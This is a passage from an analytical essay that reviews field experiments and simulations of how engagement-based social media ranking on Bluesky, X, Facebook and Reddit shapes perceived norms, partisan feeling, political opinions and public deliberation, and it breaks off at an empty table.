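- **Political attitudes.** Sceptics expect little change even when an experiment lasts for weeks or months, while critics expect the effects to grow.
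- **Persistence.** If ranking works partly by changing whom people follow, its effects should outlast a return to a chronological feed. If feeds mostly reflect existing tastes, switching back should leave little trace.
- **Argument.** Critics expect engagement ranking to make debate more hostile and to drive some people out of it. Sceptics expect people to argue in much the same way under any ranking.

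## Do feeds change what people think others accept?

In a field experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users, researchers tested whether people correct for a feed's slant. They gave participants different feeds from the same network and asked what others in that network do and approve of. The answers differed by feed, whereas they should have matched if participants had corrected for the ranking.

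### Eight weeks on Bluesky

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment by William Brady and ten colleagues. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who were active on Bluesky and randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Facebook. The control feed showed the newest posts first. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to the small number of extreme accounts that post a great deal. Participants answered a weekly survey, and the researchers analysed about 20 million posts to see what people across the network were posting.

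The engagement feed contained roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and politics than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3 per cent for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80 probably describes outrage alone. Just under a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological feed had the same share, political posts made up almost two-fifths of the engagement feed.

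People's beliefs about their network changed too. Those with the engagement feed overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party, especially after the election. They were also less accurate at judging how acceptable their network found toxic posts.

The university's two accounts differ on the direction of that second error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which would mean they overestimated others' tolerance. According to Kellogg Insight, users thought their network was *less* tolerant than it was. Both accounts describe the result as surprising, but only the Kellogg version would have surprised the researchers, because Brady had theorised that a feed full of hostility makes people seem more accepting of extreme views. Brady's explanation, as reported by Kellogg Insight, is that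 toxic posts often draw objections, and a user who keeps seeing the resulting fights may conclude that the network disapproves of such posts.

The Kellogg version is therefore more likely to be right, and it complicates the critics' case. Engagement ranking did mislead people, but it seems to have made toxic talk look less acceptable than it was. A user who sees one quarrel after another can wrongly conclude both that everybody hates the other party and that most people are tired of the shouting.

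The mother could learn two things from her feed in the same way. She might infer from a post attacking negligent parents that people disapprove of letting a nine-year-old walk to school, and from two hundred angry replies that people disapprove of calling parents negligent. The Bluesky surveys covered beliefs of the second kind, about how people may speak to each other, and beliefs about partisan dislike. Neither account mentions a question about what others think of any particular offline behaviour, the kind of belief that made her start driving.

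The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. This result is hard to interpret because there was little behaviour for a feed to alter. According to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic, moral or emotional posts, whichever feed they had. If one participant in fifty regularly wrote toxic posts, each feed would have had about thirteen such people, too few to show whether the ranking encouraged them, although people like them write much of what everyone else sees.

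### The "diversified extremity" feed

People with the third feed saw less outrage and toxicity than those with the engagement feed, and they had a more accurate idea of how acceptable toxic posts were. After the election they also said they enjoyed Bluesky more, which counts against the common assumption that users would miss the conflict.

The accounts also differ on how the feed chose posts. Northwestern University describes a feed that ranked "super-posters" lower, reduced the chance of toxic posts appearing and raised the chance of constructive ones. Kellogg Insight reports that the feed made no judgement about content and only reduced the reach of accounts that engagement ranking tends to favour. If Kellogg Insight is right, the fall in toxicity shows that those accounts were more likely to post toxic content. If the feed also selected against toxic posts directly, part of the fall was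 a result of its design, and the feed would depend on the kind of classifier whose errors affect some groups more than others.

Most of the advantages the university reports are over the engagement feed. A chronological feed also exposed people to less contentious material, so the case for the more elaborate design depends on whether it gives a more accurate picture than a chronological feed does. In principle it could, because a chronological feed favours people who post often.

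Bluesky's users lean to the left, and the weeks around a presidential election are unusually tense. The researchers also built the engagement feed themselves to imitate commercial ranking. X heavily lowers a post's score if it predicts that the user will block the poster or click "not interested", so its feed might distort beliefs more or less than theirs did.

### Too high and too low

The Bluesky participants already had years of impressions from other platforms and the news. Simulated networks remove most of that background. The four preregistered experiments in *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* used a simulated social media site where the researchers controlled the ranking. Some of the algorithms weighted both active engagement, such as likes, and passive engagement, such as time spent looking.

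Ranking by engagement filled the feeds with political posts that were moral, emotional or favourable to the participant's own side. Participants then overestimated how common it was to post such things, which is an error about a descriptive norm (what people do). The surprising error on Bluesky, apparently an underestimate, concerned an injunctive norm (what people approve of), so both findings can be true.

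The researchers also tried a bridging algorithm, which favours posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. It reduced moral and emotional content in the feed, and participants then underestimated how common some of that content was.

This second error is strong evidence that people take their estimates from the feed. The first error could also occur if people arrived convinced that social media is full of rage and gave a high answer whatever they saw, but then they would have guessed too high after the calmer feed as well. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 16 per cent of a network's posts are moral or emotional, and the engagement feed shows 30 per cent and the bridging feed 8 per cent. People who settle halfway between the truth and their feed will answer 23 per cent after the engagement feed and 12 per cent after the bridging feed. People who always expect rage will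 answer above 16 per cent after both.

It also complicates the remedy, because a platform that calms its feed can give users a false impression of harmony. A politician or parent who trusts that impression may be badly surprised at a public meeting.

Simulations probably exaggerate how far people rely on a feed, because participants have little other information. A user of a real platform may know some of the people she follows, and the mother could ask another parent at the school gate. In the experiments, participants who saw more moral and emotional posts also intended to post more of them, and their inflated estimates statistically accounted for this. That fits the theory that people copy what they believe is normal. However, the researchers assigned feeds at random but could not assign beliefs, so something else about the angrier feeds, such as the mood they put people in, might have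 affected both the estimates and the intentions. On Bluesky, the researchers measured real behaviour and found no significant change.

### How a few angry posts become an angry crowd

Researchers studied how people read individual posts before anyone had tested whole feeds in this way. In Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues' *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), readers saw more outrage in tweets than the writers reported, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in each of three studies. They did not overestimate happiness. Readers who used social media more to learn about politics tended to overestimate outrage more, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

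The researchers then tested what happens when people read many such tweets together. They built two newsfeeds whose writers had reported equal outrage. Readers had judged the writers of one feed to be much angrier than they were, and had judged the writers of the other fairly accurately. Among 600 people assigned to one feed or the other, those who saw the first rated the network's collective outrage at 5.82 out of 7, compared with 3.53 for those who saw the second.

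Much of that gap came from the design, since a feed of angry-looking tweets will naturally look angry. A more informative difference is that other readers, who had judged the same misleading tweets one at a time, gave them an average rating of 5.30, about half a point lower than the rating for the group. People seem to give the angriest posts extra weight when they judge a crowd. If so, a ranking system that moves a few furious posts to the top could let them shape a user's impression of the network out of proportion to their number.

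In a further experiment with 1,200 people, the misleading feed changed beliefs about norms. Participants thought new outraged tweets were more appropriate for that network. They also thought its members felt much colder towards the opposing party, at 16 on a feeling thermometer compared with 48. The finding about partisan dislike matches what happened later on Bluesky, but the finding about appropriateness goes in the opposite direction, if the Kellogg account is correct. One possible reason is that the researchers picked the tweets singly from a database, so participants probably saw anger without the arguments that follow it on a live platform. Outrage also differs from toxicity, and people may welcome anger about an injustice while disliking insults.

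Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the first three studies, but reproduced all the reported effects after correcting it. A more serious limit is that the researchers knew how outraged each tweet's author had felt, but not how outraged the group was as a whole. They could therefore show that one feed raised estimates of the group's outrage relative to the other, but not how wrong either estimate was. They also could not fully distinguish readers who read too much into a tweet from tweet authors who wrote more angrily than they felt. Because the researchers chose the tweets by hand, the experiments show only what a slanted feed can do to someone's beliefs about a network. The evidence that engagement ranking produces such a feed comes from the later work.

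### A label on one post

One recent experiment found no effect on norms. Geber and Stahel (2026), in *Recommended to you*, surveyed 1,021 social media users in Switzerland about digital immortality, the idea that technology could let people interact with someone who has died, for instance through a chatbot. They chose this topic because few people have settled views on it, so outside cues might have more influence.

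Each participant saw one invented post, which either praised the idea or warned against it. The post either had no label or was labelled as recommended by an online friend, as "algorithmically recommended", or as algorithmically recommended because it was the most read. Participants then rated how common and how important it was to discuss the subject or act on it, among people around them and among social media users.

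The labels made no detectable difference to beliefs about discussing the issue (p = 0.898) or about acting on it, such as considering a digital replica of oneself (p = 0.988). A p-value of 0.898 means that if the labels had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about nine times in ten. The sample was large enough to detect small effects, so the study probably didn't miss one by chance.

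This result is compatible with the Bluesky and simulation findings because Geber and Stahel kept the content the same and changed the stated reason for showing it, while the other researchers changed which posts people saw and how many of each kind. The mother would learn very little about other parents from a note under a single post saying that an algorithm recommended it, but a few dozen posts over two weeks condemning parents like her would seem to tell her a lot, even if none had a label.

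Geber and Stahel call their experiment a conservative test and suggest that beliefs about norms may need repeated exposure to change. The topic may also have been too unfamiliar for people to have any idea what others thought. Another possible weakness is that many people shown the "online friend" label may have barely noticed it. The researchers checked this by asking participants whether social contacts had recommended the post. That group's average answer was 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, higher than the other groups' scores of about 2 but still on the side of disagreement.

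The experiment does count against the simpler theory that people treat an algorithm's recommendation as a sign of social approval in itself. Even the label "most read", which openly refers to other people's behaviour, had no effect here. If that holds for more familiar subjects, platforms would gain little by relabelling posts and would do better to change the mix of posts they show.

### The platform and the town

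Geber and Stahel asked participants separately about their own social environment and about social media users in general, and the answers differed. The table shows participants' beliefs about discussing digital immortality, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows how much higher a person's own intention to discuss it was, on the same scale, for each extra point of belief, with the other beliefs held constant.

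| Belief | Average answer | Difference in own intention |
|---|---|---|
| Many people around me discuss it | 2.40 | 0.24 |
| People around me find discussing it important | 2.77 | 0.25 |
| Many social media users discuss it | 3.10 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Social media users find discussing it important | 3.46 | 0.16 |

People thought the subject was discussed more actively online than in their own circle, but their intentions were more closely linked to their beliefs about their own circle. Beliefs about social media users had no significant link with intentions to act on the issue. These are correlations, and someone who already wants to discuss a topic may assume that friends do too. Still, they suggest that a feed could badly distort what people believe about "everyone on X" with little effect on what they do, unless the distortion spreads to their beliefs about people they know.

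The experiments on whole feeds do not test whether mistaken beliefs about a platform spread to beliefs about people offline. The Bluesky surveys asked about participants' networks, and the simulations asked about an artificial one. A person with the engagement feed might have misjudged opinion on Bluesky but still judged her neighbors correctly. A belief can also be accurate about the platform but wrong about society. If a fifth of the posts on a site condemn parents who let children walk, a user who says so is right about the site, even if only one parent in twenty disapproves.

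*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey studies with 1,090 Americans. Participants estimated that about 43 per cent of Reddit's active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over eighteen months, but an earlier analysis of Reddit's data had found about 3 per cent. Participants in the first study also estimated that those accounts produced 38 per cent of all the site's content, toxic or harmless, which was close to the true figure of 33 per cent. They had a fair idea of how much these accounts posted but did not realise how few of them there were.

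The size of the error depends on what counts as severely toxic. The 3 per cent figure is based only on comments that scored at least 0.9 on Jigsaw's classifier. At a threshold of 0.5, a third of the accounts had posted such a comment, and the overestimate falls to about 8 percentage points. Participants had read how the original analysis defined toxicity, and in the second study they were good at identifying which comments met that definition, so misunderstanding it does not explain most of the gap.

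Feeds may not be the main cause of this error. People who spent more time on Reddit, or on social media generally, were no less accurate than others. Lee and colleagues mention two other possible causes, news coverage of online abuse and a general habit of overestimating small groups. Either would mislead someone who never opened the site. This supports the sceptics' point that an inflated belief about other users does not prove that ranking inflated it.

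Lee and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about a platform affect beliefs about the country. They gave some of their 611 participants the true figures and the others a short history of Reddit. Those who learned the figures felt better, thought that the moral character of Americans was declining less, and were more likely to realise that others also wanted less harmful content online. Their cynicism and their general trust in people did not change. So errors about a platform seem to affect some beliefs about society, at least for the duration of a survey. However, the experiment changed those beliefs by supplying facts and did not alter anyone's feed.

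### A test of the whole chain

Evidence is missing on the full path from how feeds rank posts to what users believe about people offline. Until recently, only the platforms could have collected it. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that open networks such as Bluesky let independent researchers directly change the recommendation system, the app or the moderation service while people keep using the live site. Researchers could use the same approach to vary the feed and measure users' beliefs about several groups at once.

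Such a study would randomly assign people to an engagement feed, a chronological feed or a feed sampled to match the network, and record what each person saw. It would ask them to estimate how many people do something and how many disapprove of it, first among the accounts they follow and then in a group outside the platform, such as voters of their own party. Researchers would also ask random samples of both groups about their own behaviour and approval, which would supply the true values the 2023 experiments lacked. The questions should cover ordinary conduct, such as letting a child walk to school, as well as how people talk online.

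If critics are right, people with the engagement feed will be wrong about both groups, and more wrong about the groups they seldom meet. If they are wrong only about the accounts they follow, feeds distort their picture of the platform, but they keep that picture separate from the rest of their lives. If the records showed very different feeds but beliefs about both groups stayed the same, the evidence would favour the sceptics. Another set of participants could receive regular figures on how few accounts wrote most of the posts, to test whether people correct for a slant once they know about it.

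The study would need to be large. If people's estimates of how many others disapprove have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a single survey of 2,000 participants in three equal groups would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points between two feeds. If the effect on beliefs about people offline were a quarter as big, they would need sixteen times as many participants, or about 32,000. Surveying the same people repeatedly would reduce that number. Assigning feeds to individuals would still not measure any effect of ranking on what authors write.

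## Do feeds change political attitudes, and do the changes last?

Researchers have studied people's own political attitudes far more often than their beliefs about what others accept. For several years the best evidence, from a trial on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, suggested that ranking made little difference. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one and followed them for three months.

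After the change of feed, people spent much less time on both platforms, and more of what they saw was political or came from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet Guess and colleagues detected no change in affective polarization, polarization over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

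That result fits the sceptics' view, but most of these users had spent years with ranked feeds, so the trial could test only the effect of leaving one, not of joining one.

### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked "For You" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so researchers could test the effects of switching in either direction without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76 per cent had previously used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. About 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

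Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed gave more conservative answers than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. These estimates are imprecise. For the Trump question, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

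Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The table gives the average for each group, in per cent.

| Answer or behaviour | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
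| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

After seven weeks, people who had stayed on the chronological feed answered differently from everyone else. Those who had switched to the ranked feed answered much like its long-standing users, and long-standing users who had left it hardly changed. The similarity between new and long-standing users of the ranked feed is only suggestive, because people had chosen their original feed themselves.

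The study was large enough to detect a reversal. If leaving the ranked feed had undone the effect of joining it, the index should have fallen by about 0.12. It rose by 0.017, and judging by the reported p-value, a true fall of more than about 0.03 is unlikely.

People's views shifted on particular issues, but neither switch changed their partisanship or affective polarization (how they felt about the other side). These shifts came mainly from Republicans and independents, though Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to compare political groups reliably.

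Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed, compared with 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed, and liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both. The share of posts from news organisations changed far more, falling from 26.7 per cent in the chronological feed to 11.3 per cent in the ranked feed, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent and from entertainment accounts from 42.4 to 51.6 per cent. The shift in opinion could therefore owe as much to the loss of news reporting as to the extra conservative posts. The experiment can't separate the two because participants saw all these changes at once.

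### Why the effect might outlast the ranking

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because people follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them afterwards. More people in the group that switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts, especially those of activists, with no matching rise for liberal accounts. By the end of the trial, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 60 per cent higher in these people's *chronological* feeds than in those of people who had never switched. The researchers found no such difference before the trial.

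This could reconcile the X results with those from 2020. Facebook users who moved to a chronological feed kept the friends and pages they had added under the ranked one, so the comparison could have missed much of the algorithm's influence, as such a comparison did in Lum and Lazovich's simulation. Trials in which people left Facebook altogether fit this explanation, since leaving also removes the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which leaving reduced a measure of political polarization. In another trial, in 2020, leaving reduced net votes for Trump, but by too little to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

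The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The study had data on followed accounts for only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed, so a difference of 3.7 points is about ten extra people following a conservative account. Some may have followed these accounts because their opinions had already changed. A person might also be persuaded by a post in the first week and stay persuaded, whatever appeared in the feed later.

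People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently to ranking. They were older and better educated on average, and more of them used X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on characteristics like these, but reweighting cannot correct for traits they did not measure, such as a strong desire to control what one sees.

No one in the trial was switched to the ranked feed and then back again. The claim that its effects last comes from comparing people new to the ranked feed with people who had already used it for an unknown time. A direct test would give chronological users the ranked feed for seven weeks, switch them back, and survey them again months later. For half of them, it could also remove the accounts they had newly followed, to test whether those accounts sustain the change in opinion.

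Even so, the random assignment shows that some people would not have followed conservative accounts, at least not that summer, if the algorithm had not introduced them to those accounts. This is some evidence against the view that feeds mostly reflect existing tastes.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between feeds changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position or number of hostile political posts. *Science* published the trial in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed before it appeared on screen. A language model checked each political post for the eight anti-democratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used, and a post expressing at least four counted as hostile. About a tenth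 of the posts people normally saw met this threshold.

The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of ordinary use followed by a week of altered feeds. It consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

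The day after the trial, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Each result is only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.035), but the two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone, because feelings moved in opposite directions, as predicted.

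Oddly, a 23 per cent increase in hostile posts had as large an effect as a 91 per cent cut. If the effect were proportional to the number of hostile posts, the increase should have cooled feelings by only about half a degree. The confidence interval, from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees, includes that figure, so the true effect of adding posts may be much smaller than the estimate. The added posts may also have had an unusually strong effect, because they attacked the other side from the reader's own point of view.

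The re-ranking also changed people's moods while they scrolled. In short surveys placed inside the feed, anger was about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale when people saw fewer hostile posts and about 5 points higher when they saw more. The final survey found no difference in emotions, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effect on mood was probably short-lived. However, that survey asked how often people had felt each emotion over the past week, so it might have missed brief bursts of anger.

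The trial gives no evidence about how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello says they might fade or build up over time. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, but the comparison doesn't cover duration, and the shifts might have disappeared within a week.

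The result is compatible with the 2023 trial, which found no effect on affective polarization. A chronological feed still contains hostile posts from the accounts a person follows, and it removes far fewer than nine-tenths of them.

### Five rankings during an election

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique in a trial of 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. Their extension altered Facebook, X and Reddit together. The team chose two rankings and selected three more through a competition among researchers. They then randomly assigned each participant to one of the five or to the platforms' normal ranking.

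| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that classifiers rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 (significant) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that broke with expectations, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat | −0.020 |
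| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044 (significant) |

The two rankings with "bridging" in their names used Jigsaw's classifiers to score posts by tone. Diverse Approval is closer to the bridging algorithm tested in the simulated networks, although it used a language model to predict whether both sides would approve of a post.

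Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 49th percentile. On a narrower measure, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of roughly 40, but this change was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Participants seemed to feel slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant by itself.

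Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. General trust in other people rose a little. Participants also reported somewhat worse experiences on social media, and of the two main survey effects, this one has the stronger statistical support. The decline came mostly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, so one of the two rankings that clearly reduced polarization also made the platforms less pleasant. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced polarization about as much, with no significant decline in people's experiences.

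Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These changes are small in minutes but not trivial as a share of use, because participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit through the browser. The increase on X is about a tenth of normal use, which suggests that X's ranking was not maximizing the time people spent there. Diverse Approval was the exception, cutting time on X by half a minute.

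The trial ran long enough to provide better evidence than a one-week study about whether effects last while people keep using the new ranking. Participants answered surveys just before the election and again in January, when most had used the altered feeds for three or four months. The main analysis combines the two surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew or faded between them. Nobody surveyed participants after the extension had stopped working. Stray and colleagues argue that fading matters less for a ranking than for a one-off exercise, because a platform can keep the ranking in place indefinitely.

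### How the results fit together

| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Time before survey | Affective polarization | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | Up to 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | No detectable change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
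| X, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer to other party | Not a main outcome |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts added | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder to other party | Not a main outcome |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five new rankings, averaged | About 1 to 4 months | 0.027 standard deviations lower | Not a main outcome |

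The trials conflict less than they appear to. The 2020 trial found no detectable change in affective polarization and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a significant fall, but the effects could be nearly the same size. The 2020 trial could reliably detect only changes of about 0.03 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect the size of the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

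The figures in degrees are not quite comparable either. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees in the larger trial is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. That gap also shrinks when people feel less warmly towards their own party.

There is no sign so far that effects on partisan feeling build up over time. At 2.1 degrees a week, the shift would reach about 18 degrees in two months. But participants in the longer trial spent under nine minutes a day on the altered sites, compared with 44 minutes a day on X in the one-week trial. Reducing the 18 degrees in proportion leaves between three and four, still more than twice the shift that Stray and colleagues measured. The comparison is crude because the rankings differed, but it supports an effect that levels off more than one that keeps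 growing.

Opinions on current events may be easier to change than feelings about parties. An American who has voted Republican for thirty years has a settled view of Democrats, but may have only a vague impression of a new criminal investigation or a foreign president. A feed that supplies much of what they hear about such a subject can influence them more. For the same reason, opinions on a new question about local children might be easier to change than party loyalty, although none of these trials tested such a question.

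The results also depend on when and where the researchers ran the trials. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith quotes Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker's warning that findings about Twitter four years ago may not apply to X today. The same caution applies to the 2023 trial, because X has since replaced the algorithm it tested.

### What trials of individuals leave out

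A trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered people leaves their friends' feeds alone. If a platform changed everyone's ranking, each person would also hear from friends whose attitudes had moved. Suppose the new feed shifts a person's attitude by d directly, and that people also take on a fraction s of the average shift among their friends. Then:

total shift = d ÷ (1 − s)

With d at 0.03 standard deviations and s at one half, both chosen for illustration, the total is 0.06, twice what the trial would measure. If friends have little influence, the total is close to d, and if people react against their friends' new views, it is smaller than d. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than the one they measured, partly because friends influence each other and partly because their extension could not alter feeds on phones. They also expect writers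 to adapt to the new ranking, which is the supply effect that Clementson describes. Their design could not test any of these expectations.

Changing the ranking for a few users may also reorganise the wider debate. When Pisani and colleagues gave a chronological feed to a random tenth of users in their model of Italian Twitter, the separation between the audiences of different politicians and news outlets fell in 86 per cent of simulations. Campaigns to make users warier of misinformation barely changed that separation, even when the campaigns reached everyone. But the simulated users can only retweet accounts that they retweeted the month before. The model therefore leaves out new follows, which may be the main way that X's algorithm has lasting effects.

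### Opinions and what people feel able to say

A survey of attitudes can miss a change in what seems acceptable to say, just as the YouTube experiments would have missed the mother's reason for driving. A father might still think that a nine-year-old can walk to school alone but stop defending that view at school meetings because he now expects other parents to turn on him.

The 2023 results could include both this kind of change and real changes of opinion. A person who had always considered the Trump investigations illegitimate might have hesitated to say so, even to a pollster, until a feed showed many others saying it. The median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed, so users saw plenty of evidence of approval. The effect was also larger for criticisms of the investigations that fewer people shared, which Gauthier and colleagues take as a sign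 that it was concentrated among loyal Trump supporters. Such people might have already agreed with the criticisms and become more willing to say so. But participants answered online, with no interviewer to embarrass them, so a real change of opinion is the simpler explanation. Researchers could help separate the two by asking people both what they think and what they would say under their own name at a public meeting.

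The shift in policy priorities doesn't fit neatly into either category. Someone can come to see immigration as the most pressing issue without changing their mind about how many immigrants to admit. If many people's priorities change in the same way, politicians will spend more time on the issues that have moved up and less on others.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge came closest to measuring a norm when it asked people how far they thought supporters of the other party would justify threats and violence. The five rankings together did not change these beliefs. The Challenging Stereotypes ranking, designed to correct false beliefs about opponents, if anything made people think their opponents were more tolerant of violence, though the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

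## What ranked feeds do to public deliberation about values

Attitude surveys measure individual opinions, so they can miss problems in how people deliberate together. A school might have to decide whether pupils under ten need an adult on the walk home. The debate could go badly even if no parent's opinion had changed, because some parents kept quiet or each side misjudged the other. How the parents reach their decision matters a great deal, because no later event will prove anyone right about how much risk a childhood should contain.

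### What a good debate needs

One requirement of the deliberative tradition, as Helberger (2019) explains in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, is that everyone should have an equal chance to take part. Learned filters threaten this most directly. If a classifier marks down the comment from the father who wrote that his son "got his ass home", fewer people will read his opinion of the rule than if he had written it in standard English.

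Some reformers would guarantee every speaker a minimum reach, but that would not help people who never post. *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?* (Shearer, 2026) reports that most Americans chat privately about news online and only about a quarter post publicly. The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn, whom Helberger quotes, set a less demanding standard, which is that everything worth saying gets said, even if not everyone speaks. By that standard, the father's low ranking matters only if nobody else makes his point.

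People also need to hear the other side's reasons, and entrenchment would make that rarer. If past clicks determine what people see, most readers will seldom see the arguments for a view that started with fewer clicks. Engagement ranking might do better, since X's algorithm promoted posts at odds with users' values. But a post that calls parents negligent may contain no reasons, and the mother could read such posts every evening without learning why anybody supports the rule.

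Engagement ranking makes people worse at judging what others think. Suppose parents disagree about a rule, but most on both sides would accept a crossing guard instead. If each side thinks the other is fanatical, nobody will bother to propose that compromise. People with the engagement feed on Bluesky similarly misjudged others, overestimating how much they disliked the opposing party.

The last requirement is that people be willing to revise their values. A feed that keeps showing users more of what they chose in the past gives them fewer occasions to do so. ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* describes experiments in which repeated exposure often pulled people's beliefs towards what they saw, and reports that mixing random posts into a personalised feed could help. However, someone who drifts towards whatever she sees most often has changed her mind without weighing any reasons.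 Whether people's attitudes change is therefore poor evidence of how willing they are to revise their values.

If the sceptics are right, people's own habits are the main obstacle. A parent who scrolls past every argument for the rule will not consider one just because a platform ranks it higher.

### One feed, four theories of democracy

Theories of democracy give these requirements different weight, and Helberger compares three of them. In liberal theories, citizens mainly choose their representatives, and they may read what they like as long as they know enough to vote. The media must sound what the political scientist John Zaller called a "burglar alarm" when something urgent happens. Otherwise, a recommender based on these theories can show people only the entertainment they want.

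In participatory theories of democracy, citizens should take an active part in politics. A participatory recommender would show everyone the same main issues and all the significant interests in society, in language that encourages people to get involved. Deliberative theories add that people form their preferences by comparing views, rather than starting with fixed ones. A deliberative recommender would therefore use data about a reader to find arguments she has not yet considered. This use of personalisation would widen debate, although critics usually blame personalisation for narrowing it.

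Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, add a critical theory, which gives priority to marginalised voices, and turn all four into measurements. Two of these use the same formula:

score = Σ target share × ln(target share ÷ share in the feed)

A score of 0 means that the feed matches the target. For "calibration", the target is the mix of subjects the user has read before. For "representation", it is a mix of opinions that depends on the theory of democracy. Participatory theory uses the mix found in everything the site could have recommended, deliberative theory gives every opinion an equal share, and critical theory reverses the existing mix so that the rarest opinions get the largest share.

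Suppose a news site shows the mother twenty articles. Ten are about the proposed school rule, with eight in favour and two against, which matches the balance across all the site's articles about it. The other ten cover sport, food and so on. Only a tenth of her past reading was about school politics.

| Theory | Measure | Score | What would bring it to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
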